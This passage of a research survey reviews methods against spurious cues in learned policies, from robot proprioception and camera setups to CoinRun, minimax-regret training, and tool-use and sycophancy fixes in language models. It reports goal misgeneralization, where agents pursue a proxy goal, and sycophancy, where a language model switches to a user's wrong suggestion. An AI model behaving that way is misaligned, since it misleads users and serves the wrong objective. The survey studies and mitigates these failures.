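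The readings mattered more in 20 composite tasks, each a chain of two or three steps. Policies succeeded 28.4% of the time without readings, 34.4% with the current reading added alongside the images, and 39.0% when the action-generating part received the last eight readings. To check that the extra history was responsible, Zhao and colleagues also trained a policy that received the current reading eight times. It succeeded 30.8% of the time, so most of the improvement came from how the readings changed over time.

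Past readings helped only up to a point. On the shorter tasks, success fell when the policy received long sequences of readings, up to 96 frames, and the drop was largest for knobs and switches. Recent readings also reveal the robot's last movements, which a cloned policy can repeat.

The 16 proprioception numbers in this experiment include the position of the robot's mobile base in the kitchen as well as the pose of its hand and gripper. Part of the benefit may therefore come from knowing where the robot is in the room, which a wrist camera often can't show.

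### Familiar and shifted tests

The results disagree partly because the experiments measured different things. Zhao and colleagues tested new episodes of their training tasks, so their figures show how much removal lowers performance while the usual correlations hold, but not how much it helps when a correlation breaks. A loss of 3 points in familiar kitchens and a gain of 85 points at new table heights can both be correct, and someone deploying a robot would have to weigh them by how often its surroundings change.

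Variety in the training data may also matter. In *AnchorVLA4D* (2026), adding the readings raised success in simulation from 40.6% to 51.0% but lowered it from 60% to 50% on a real robot opening a drawer. *AnchorVLA4D* attributes the difference to the data: the simulated set had far more varied tasks and movements, while the real set was small enough for the policy to memorise trajectories. That fits the linear example, in which a cue should get more weight when its correlation holds across more of the situations the policy will meet. The drawer result is weak evidence by itself, though, because it is a ten-point difference on a single task.

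This can't explain everything, because under familiar conditions π₀ lost 30 points in ReViP but almost nothing in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*.

### Zeroing the readings after training

The difference more likely comes from how the two teams removed the readings. Li and colleagues describe setting the state input to zero but don't mention retraining the policy without it, so they appear to have masked readings that the policy had learned to use. The policy would then receive an input that never occurred in its training. If the input is a list of joint angles, a row of zeros also describes a real posture, which is usually not the robot's actual one.

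Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ViewPACT*, compared the two procedures on LIBERO. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Policy | With readings | Readings zeroed after training | Trained without readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 64.6 | 19.3 | 67.8 |
| Diffusion policy, convolutional network | 65.1 | 1.6 | 50.5 |
| Diffusion policy, transformer | 52.7 | 0.9 | 45.0 |
| Diffusion policy, transformer with DINO image features | 68.6 | not reported | 68.0 |
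| π₀.₅ | 96.6 | 96.5 | not reported |

Zeroing the proprioceptive readings lowered ACT's performance by 45 points, but training without them raised it by 3. ACT had learned to depend on proprioception but did not need it for these tasks, which the masking test alone would not have shown. The convolutional diffusion policy lost 63.5 points from zeroing the readings and 14.6 from retraining without them, so it does benefit from them, though much less than the masking test suggests. The transformer lost almost nothing when it used image features from DINO, a vision model pretrained on a large collection of images.

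Two LIBERO results for π₀ follow the same pattern. Zeroing its readings lowered success by 3.7 points in ReViP's test, while fine-tuning it without them raised success by 0.7 points in the other team's. The teams trained their models separately, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that the fall from 70% to 40% on ReViP's real robot overstates how much performance a policy loses when trained without readings. The 17 trials in which the masked robot carried on without the cup are also hard to interpret, since a policy trained without readings might have gone back for the cup more or less often.

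Retraining doesn't always make up for the loss. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a small policy without proprioception succeeded in 33.8%, 18.2%, 44.0% and 2.0% of trials on the four LIBERO suites, failing mostly at grasping. Yet when it was tested on recorded demonstrations, its error in the hand's position was only 0.93 to 1.03 times the full policy's. A policy confused by a blank input would have made larger errors on the recordings too. The problem appeared only when the policy controlled the arm itself. The same gap between held-out accuracy and task performance makes causal confusion hard to detect. Model size and pretraining probably account for some of the contrast with π₀, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

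Masking tests still show what a trained policy relies on. π₀.₅ lost 0.1 points with the readings masked, so it was barely using them in these scenes. However, measuring how much a restriction lowers performance requires comparing two policies, each trained with the inputs it will have in use.

### What the cameras have to replace

A policy trained without proprioception must infer from images any information about the arm that the task requires. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* tests this by changing the cameras in the pen task, using only policies that receive no proprioceptive readings.

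| Wrist cameras | Overhead camera | Success at new heights | Success at new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 22% | 13% |
| One, ordinary | yes | 87% | 27% |
| Two, ordinary | yes | 92% | 40% |
| One, wide-angle | yes | 92% | 50% |
| Two, wide-angle | yes | 98% | 58% |
| Two, wide-angle | no | 100% | 100% |

(The figure of 87% for one ordinary camera doesn't match the 47 successes in 60 trials that the paper reports elsewhere for what seems to be the same set-up, which would be 78%.)

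At new heights, most of the improvement came from adding the first wrist camera. Widening the camera coverage further helped mainly with horizontal shifts. An ordinary wrist camera can lose sight of the pen holder once it moves, which leaves a policy without proprioceptive readings little information to act on. With only the overhead camera, removing proprioception still improved success, but the rate stayed below 25%.

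The last row describes a second restriction, removing the overhead camera. When the table or the holder moves, the overhead image changes, but a camera on the hand records nearly the same picture as in training once the hand is near the object. Removing the overhead camera therefore took away another input tied to the old layout without removing information the robot needed. The benefit was larger in harder tests. Removing the camera raised success from 0% to 100% with the table at 100 cm, and from 0% to 80% with the holder moved by 20 cm. These policies had two wide-angle cameras on the hand, and a robot with a narrower view would probably have needed the overhead image.

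LIBERO is an easy setting for policies without proprioception because its fixed scenes make the arm's position fairly easy to judge from the images. Real robots often have fewer useful views. ReViP's arm, for example, had one wrist camera and one scene camera. A single set of images also doesn't show how the arm has been moving, which is why the eight-frame history was useful in Zhao and colleagues' composite tasks.

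Some researchers train the network to predict the readings from images instead of giving it the readings as input. Tu and colleagues tried this with the policies trained without readings. The transformer diffusion policy improved from 45.0% to 48.7%, but ACT fell from 67.8% to 65.1% and the convolutional policy from 50.5% to 45.5%. Tu and colleagues suggest that predicting the robot's own pose doesn't teach the network where the objects are. When they trained a policy with only images as input to predict the poses of both the hand and the object, average success from new camera positions rose from 37.4% to 78.4% on five other simulated tasks.

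### How the robot expresses its actions

Even with excellent cameras, removing proprioception works only if the right movement can be specified without knowing the arm's posture. In the pen task, the policy without proprioception succeeded 98% of the time at new heights and 58% at new positions when it predicted how far to move the hand from its current position. Versions of the same policy that predicted the hand's absolute position, absolute joint angles, or changes in joint angles succeeded 100% of the time in familiar conditions but 0% at both new heights and new positions.

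The absolute versions fail because the right target changes when the table moves, while the wrist camera's picture stays almost the same. Changes in joint angle fail because their effect depends on the arm's pose, which a policy that receives only the wrist camera's picture may be unable to infer. For example, if a one-joint arm 50 cm long is horizontal, turning the joint by 0.1 radians raises the tip by 5 cm. If the arm points 60° upwards, the same turn raises the tip by 2.5 cm and pulls it back by 4.3 cm.

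This also helps explain the poor result in ReViP's masking test. The policy on its real robot used joint positions as both input and output, so masking the readings removed information it needed to produce actions in that format. Zhao and colleagues' policies predicted hand movements relative to the hand's current pose, and they lost little performance on the shorter tasks without readings.

A policy's action format can also give it a use for proprioceptive readings. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the hand pose that eight large robot models received. At the middle of five noise levels, average success went from 93.2% to 93.1%. Averaged over all five levels, X-VLA, which gives its actions as absolute poses, lost the most, falling from 97.6% to 92.7%. MolmoAct and NORA scored exactly the same as before, as they would if they didn't use the reading. OpenVLA-OFT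 still scored 97.0% on one LIBERO suite when the reading was completely corrupted. For models like this in familiar scenes, withholding proprioception would barely reduce performance and would probably add little robustness.

Sometimes the misleading part of a reading can be separated from the useful part. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, studied a real robot that slides along two rails in front of shop shelves and stands fallen bottles upright. The rail position at the start depends on which bottle has fallen, but the movements the robot needs are much the same from one bottle to the next. They compared three ways of giving the policy its rail position and trained each on the same 2,500 demonstrations:

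| Rail position in the input | Actions for the rails | Complete success, familiar positions | Complete success, new positions and bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Absolute | 5% | 0% |
| Measured from where the episode began | Measured from where the episode began | 50% | 25% |
| Withheld | Measured from the current position | 20% | 20% |

When the position was withheld, the policy's performance did not drop under the shift, but it was lower in both tests than that of the policy given the relative position. The relative position shows how far the policy has moved since the start but not where it started, so Alvarez and colleagues in effect withheld one component of the feature and kept the rest. On their finer scale of 0 to 4 points, the policy with the relative position scored 3.30 in familiar conditions and 2.94 in new ones, compared with 2.25 and 2.56 for the policy without any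 position.

The actions changed along with the input, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed. The withheld version lost only the rail position and kept its readings of the arm and gripper. The absolute version did very badly even in familiar positions, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary policy with proprioception can do. Still, its movements in the new positions were dangerous enough that the team stopped the test.

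### Withholding the readings some of the time

In the linear example, randomising part of the data achieved most of the robustness gain with less than half of the performance loss. *SLA* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result for dropout. SLA is a large robot model built from π₀.₅ and trained with all proprioceptive readings left out of a random share of examples. The team varied this share while fine-tuning on 50 simulated two-armed tasks. They tested the policies in clean scenes like those in the demonstrations and in scenes with random clutter, lighting, backgrounds and table heights. The table gives success rates in percent.

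| Examples without readings | Clean scenes | Randomised scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.5 | 20.7 | 38.1 |
| 25% | 86.0 | 72.3 | 79.2 |
| 50% | 66.5 | 41.3 | 53.9 |
| 75% | 72.1 | 51.6 | 61.9 |
| 100% | 62.4 | 50.9 | 56.7 |

Dropping the readings from a quarter of the examples raised success by 30 points in clean scenes and more than tripled it in randomised ones. Removing the readings entirely also gave better results than keeping them in every example, in both kinds of scene. Dropping a quarter gave the best results overall, but removing them all led to the smallest loss when the scenes changed (11.5 points, compared with 13.7).

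These figures probably exaggerate the effect of dropout. Ordinary π₀.₅, the model SLA starts from, averages 58.3% on the same benchmark without SLA's extra training. That is 20 points more than SLA trained without dropout, so something else must also be wrong with that version. SLA's earlier training stage used dropout, so fine-tuning with the readings always present may have suited the model badly. The figures also fall and then rise again between dropout rates of 25% and 75%. Each comes from thousands of trials, which rules out chance in the testing, but differences between training runs could be responsible, and the team reports only one figure per setting.

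The 56.7% result for complete removal may understate what a policy without readings can do. SLA normally switches dropout off in use and gives the policy its readings. If the team also did this with the 100% version, the test gave that policy inputs that were never part of its fine-tuning.

In theory, dropout should offer little protection here, because the policy can detect when the readings are missing. The improvement in clean scenes suggests a different benefit. Examples without readings force the network to learn from the images, and a policy that uses the images well may need the readings less even when it has them. GAP is designed to produce the same effect.

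Adding noise to the readings is another partial measure, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the pen task, where the readings were accurate, it raised success at new table heights from 0% to 63%. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) examines readings that are wrong by a constant amount. On recorded data, some policies seemed partly protected against the error. When they controlled the robot, none of the 15 policies tested kept that protection, and 8 followed the error completely. When the error was large, training with noise raised success by 0 to 20 percentage points, on small samples. The diffusion policies that looked least sensitive to errors on recordings also tended to have the lowest success with perfect readings. Noise can therefore reduce performance without adding much robustness, and a test on recordings would rank these policies in the wrong order.

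### When the starting pose decides which hand to use

Removing a reading from the policy's input doesn't remove the cue if the cameras show it too. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, found such a cue in a simulated humanoid robot that has to pick up an apple and put it on a plate. Their original data used one starting pose for apples on the left, another for apples on the right, and both for apples in the centre. The policy learned to choose a hand based on the robot's starting pose instead of the apple's position.

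In one pose, the robot kept reaching with its right hand even when the apple was on its left. To find the cause, Jung and Park compared this pose with a similar one that did not have the problem, then swapped the angles of the two right-arm joints that differed most. Right-handed attempts fell from 7 of 8 to 0 of 4 in the first pose and rose from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7 in the second. Swapping two joints that differed less had no such effect (9 of 9 and 0 of 12). The samples are small, but the effect runs in both directions, and the control swaps make a general disturbance an unlikely explanation.

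Moving a joint changes both the robot's proprioceptive readings and its camera images, so the experiment doesn't show which input carried the cue. Covering the right wrist camera reduced right-handed attempts from 97% to 41%, which suggests that much of the cue came from the images. Withholding proprioception would probably not have removed that part. Withholding the wrist cameras instead would reduce overall success, because policies with them succeeded in 77% of trials across 17 starting poses, compared with 62% for policies without them. In the troublesome pose, however, the camera lowered success from 85% to 60%.

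Jung and Park got a larger improvement from new demonstrations. They replaced the two starting poses with eight and recorded demonstrations from each with the apple on either side, keeping the total almost the same (304 instead of 306). The policies kept all their inputs, but the starting pose was no longer a good predictor of which hand to use. Over six test poses, average success rose from 5.8% to 63.3% without wrist cameras and from 14.2% to 72.5% with them. Success from one pose was still only 30%, and adding demonstrations from two nearby poses raised it to 75%. These results come from one task, one robot and one family of policies.

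## Keeping the feature and changing the data or the reward

Jung and Park kept all the robot's inputs and recorded demonstrations in which its starting pose no longer predicted which hand to use. The same approach works for agents that learn from reward. The developer keeps every feature and changes the training so that relying on the cue no longer increases the agent's reward.

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where changing the data seems better than withholding a feature. A driving agent trains in a place where traffic is heavy by day and sparse at night, so it learns to associate darkness with empty roads. It then fails on a night when a special event fills the streets. Hiding the brightness would remove the false association, but a driver needs to know when it is dark. Training on busy nights would break the correlation and leave both features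 available.

Enough variety of this kind removes the need to work out in advance which feature is the cue, but someone has to produce the busy nights or judge the agent's decisions one by one.

### Exploration and the moving coin

The easiest source of such situations is the agent itself. *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (Lyle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes an exploration strategy in which the agent tests hypotheses about causes by acting on the environment. Gajcin and Dusparic describe the method as forcing the agent into states that challenge the correlations it may have learned. Lyle and colleagues report that it avoids causal confusion better than earlier methods.

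Exploration can break a correlation only if the agent's own actions can break it, which is not true in every environment. It is true in the Frozen T-Maze, where an agent that wanders off its usual route finds out that its location doesn't reveal the signal.

In the video game CoinRun, for example, the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but appears to use them for the wrong goal.

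The agents had trained on a wide variety of automatically generated layouts, but this didn't help because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Placing it at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level.

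Other tasks need more variation. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Another of their mazes shows that someone also has to decide what the agent should do when two features no longer appear together. They rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training made that choice wrong, since the rewarded object had always been both yellow and a line. More data would help only if its rewards favoured either colour or shape.

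### An adversary that looks for failures

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why including a few training levels where the cue misleads may not be enough to stop a policy from following it. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cue misleads in a fraction α of the training levels. A policy that follows the cue everywhere loses at most α on average. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε of the best average return can therefore stop at this policy.

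Their remedy replaces the average with the worst case. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the return it misses there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the policy trains on those. If the policy can tell the levels apart, a single policy can be optimal in all of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that loses at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it might meet later. The developer doesn't have to know what the cue is, because following it produces regret wherever it misleads.

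The guarantee assumes that training can include levels where the cue fails, that the reward is reliable in those levels, and that training gets close to the optimum, which current methods don't always do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversarial methods in three small grid worlds. One stores levels and replays those with the highest estimated regret, while the other also makes small edits to the stored levels. When the cheese was usually in the corner of the maze, ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels failed until about 10% of them had the cheese elsewhere, while both adversarial methods succeeded at 1%.

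Regret is hard to estimate because it requires knowing the best possible return in each level. When the experimenters supplied that figure, the editing method succeeded at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000. Otherwise, the method used the highest return achieved so far in the level. In a maze where the agent collects keys and earns reward for opening chests, this estimate made the editing method do worse than ordinary training. The agent seldom got a high return by chance in levels with many keys and few chests, so its regret there looked small and the adversary chose those levels too rarely.

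An adversary that can only replay levels also can't find a kind of level that never appears in training, but one that can edit levels can sometimes create it. When edits could introduce levels where the cue failed, the method prevented goal misgeneralization even though the original training levels contained none.

### Rebalancing demonstrations

Imitation learning has no reward to correct the policy during training, but a developer can change which demonstrations the policy learns from. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* takes this approach with the robot that pulled books horizontally because of the background colour. The paper's method, Cupid, traces the policy's successes and failures back to individual demonstrations.

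Cupid first runs the trained policy, 25 times in the real-robot experiments, and records the return of each run. It then estimates how much extra training weight on each demonstration would have changed the probability of each action in those runs. The score of a demonstration ξ is

score(ξ) = average over runs τ of (R(τ)/H) · Σ influence of each step of ξ on each action in τ

where R(τ) is the run's return and H is its number of steps. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and badly if it did so for failed runs. The developer removes the demonstrations with the lowest scores, or adds the highest-scoring ones from a reserve, and retrains.

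In the bookshelf task, Cupid identified horizontal pulls against a white background as the demonstrations causing the failures. Retraining on the curated data raised the success rate from 44% to 84% (from 11 to 21 of 25 trials). One competing method trained classifiers to distinguish states in successful runs from states in failed ones. It seemed to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which is present when the robot fails but doesn't cause it to pull the wrong way. A second method selected for consistent demonstrations and kept too many horizontal pulls, which vary less than vertical ones.

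Rebalancing leaves less data to train on. Suppose a set of 100 demonstrations contains 40 horizontal and 10 vertical pulls against white, and 10 horizontal and 40 vertical pulls against another colour. The colour then predicts the motion 80% of the time. Keeping 10 of each kind makes the colour uninformative, but only 40 demonstrations remain. If the set had no vertical pulls against white, no choice of demonstrations could separate the colour from the motion.

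Cupid can be used without anyone naming the cue, but the policy has to fail during test runs. If every test run had used the background that matched the book's position, there would have been few failures to trace. Scoring a full set of demonstrations also takes about as much computation as training the policy.

### Penalising unnecessary searches

Language-model agents can pick up cues from the text of a prompt. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually benefit from Python. In each run, they attached a cue to every factual question but no mathematics problems. The cue was a tag resembling a web index number, a tag reading "REFERENCE", or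 an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags.

They then gave the agent each mathematics problem twice, once with the cue and once without, so any difference in how often the agent searches comes from the cue. The table gives that difference in percentage points on two test sets, DeepMath and the easier GSM8K, before and after they added a penalty for unnecessary tool calls.

| Cue | DeepMath | GSM8K | DeepMath, with penalty | GSM8K, with penalty |
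|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index tag | +19.9 | +39.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "REFERENCE" tag | +7.7 | +20.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Answer-format instruction | +21.7 | +9.5 | 0.0 | +0.3 |

Masking would be awkward here. The answer-format instruction is a spurious cue for searching, but the agent still needs it to format its answers correctly. A reference tag might be irrelevant in one prompt and point to a needed document in another. Text also has no fixed input for "irrelevant tag" that a developer could set to zero, and the same cue can be worded in many ways.

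The shortcut formed only for search. When Yang and colleagues attached code-like tags to the mathematics problems instead, the tags caused little extra use of Python on factual questions. They attribute this to skill, since an agent that hasn't learned to use a tool well has no habit for the cue to trigger. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed at 45–50%. The cue's meaning also mattered, since attaching code-like tags to factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. The skill explanation is plausible, but it rests on one tool that the agent learned to use and one that it didn't, with a single training run of 30 steps for each cue.

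Ordinary reward doesn't discourage the habit, because an agent can search needlessly, ignore the results and still answer correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore had a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge every tool call:

total reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 for each unnecessary call

This almost eliminated the cue's effect, generally without reducing accuracy. On GSM8K problems with the web index tag, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. On DeepMath it rose from 53.4% to 55.2%, although an agent trained without any cue scored 59.0% there.

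It's less clear why the penalty worked. The cue never appeared on a mathematics problem in training, so the agent was never penalised for the exact mistake that the test measures. It may have learned to consider whether a search is necessary, or just to search less. The judge counts a call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer without it, so it could count searches on many factual questions as unnecessary. Yang and colleagues report the penalised agent's results only on mathematics, where never searching doesn't hurt performance.

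Changing the data might also have worked. With the answer-format cue, the effect on DeepMath was 11.7 points when 80% of the prompts containing the cue were search questions, and zero when 70% were. So attaching the cue to some mathematics problems might be enough, though these figures also come from single runs.

### Answering alike with and without the cue

A more direct method trains a language model to give the same answer whether or not the cue is there. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) record the model's answer to a question without the cue. They then add a misleading remark, such as the user's preference for a wrong option, and train the model to give its original answer. This requires no correct labels, because the model's own answers are the targets. A variant trains the model's internal activations, instead of its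 words, to match those it produces without the cue.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of this idea on the same data. The cue was a suggested answer, such as "I believe the answer is B", and in training it always came before the question. The table gives results in percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The second column covers test questions that the model answers correctly without a cue. Before training, the model switched to the wrong suggestion on 55.5% of these. The third and fourth columns cover questions that the model answers wrongly without a cue, and in these the suggestion came before the answer options.

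| What training makes alike | Follows a wrong suggestion after training | Follows a correct suggestion, before → after | Follows a wrong suggestion, before → after | Wrong-cue following removed, cue at the start | Same, cue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output text | 35.0 | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 | 72.0 | −20.7 |
| Internal activations | 23.6 | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 | 92.5 | 7.1 |
| Attention patterns | 27.4 | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 | 92.0 | 5.4 |
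| How often it gives the suggested answer | 4.2 | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 | 97.3 | 61.5 |

The best method cut how often the model followed wrong suggestions from 55.5% to 4.2%, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This follows from the training objective, which a model can satisfy perfectly by ignoring the suggestion. The result is much like removing the cue, even though it stays in the input. Gupta and colleagues also tried two versions of the output-text method with targets that allowed for the suggestion being right. Both mostly weakened the overall effect instead of making the model more selective about which suggestions it followed.

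When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, three of the four methods also lost almost all of their protective effect, and the model trained with the output-text version followed wrong suggestions more often than before training. Only the method that matches how often the model gives the suggested answer kept more than half of its effect. The model still contained the internal mechanism for following suggestions. A few attention heads are known to carry such cues, and resetting them to their values without the cue corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors.

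Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, use reward instead and make the cue right exactly half the time. They add a claim such as "90% of people choose X" to each question, so following it is no better than guessing between two options. On Qwen3-4B, another small language model, accuracy changed as follows:

| Claim in the prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
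| None | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Supports the right answer | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| Supports the wrong answer | 70.1% | 83.3% |

After training, a false claim lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, while a true one still raised it by 7.5. Balancing true and false claims in the training data was important for this result. When every claim in training was false, the model learned to resist claims in general, and the share of answers that stayed the same when a true claim was added fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

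Balanced data alone wasn't enough. When only correct answers were rewarded, the model ended up about where it started, so Wang and colleagues added terms to the reward. When the claim is false, a correct answer earns a bonus g and following the claim incurs a penalty g. When the claim is true, a wrong answer incurs a penalty h. With two options, always following the claim earns (1 − g)/2 on average, and always opposing it earns (1 + g − h)/2. These are equal only if h = 2g. Otherwise, the claim still predicts reward even though it doesn't help identify the right answer, so a model that doesn't know the answer can gain by using it. The results show no sign that the model learned to oppose claims, but the balanced data don't rule it out.

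The training carried over to some other cues. The share of answers that stayed the same under a false appeal to authority rose from 68.5% to 72.9%. The training didn't reduce the model's tendency to choose options in a particular position.

### Compared with withholding

Deleting a feature guarantees that the policy can't use it, provided no other input reveals it. No method that keeps the feature can guarantee this. The regret method instead guarantees that the policy loses little in any level the training environment can produce, but only if training gets close to the optimum. Balancing a cue or training for consistency provides neither guarantee, and Gupta and colleagues' results show that a lot can depend on a detail as minor as where the cue appears.

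Keeping the feature usually preserves more information than removing it. The CoinRun agent can still see the right-hand wall, and the driver can still see that it is dark. But the policy may still use the feature badly. Consistency training made a model ignore correct suggestions, and a penalty on tool calls could discourage useful searches.

The methods also differ in what the developer has to know. Withholding requires knowing which feature to remove. In practice, consistency training requires this knowledge too, because someone has to write the cue that the model learns to ignore. The regret method and Cupid don't require it, but the regret method needs a simulator that can vary the right thing and a reward that is correct in unusual situations, and Cupid needs failures to learn from. In the brake light example, a developer who already suspects the dashboard can easily cover it, whereas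 recording drives with a faulty indicator would take real work. In the traffic world, the agent may need to see what the other car is doing to avoid hitting it, so adding cars that run red lights is the more natural remedy.
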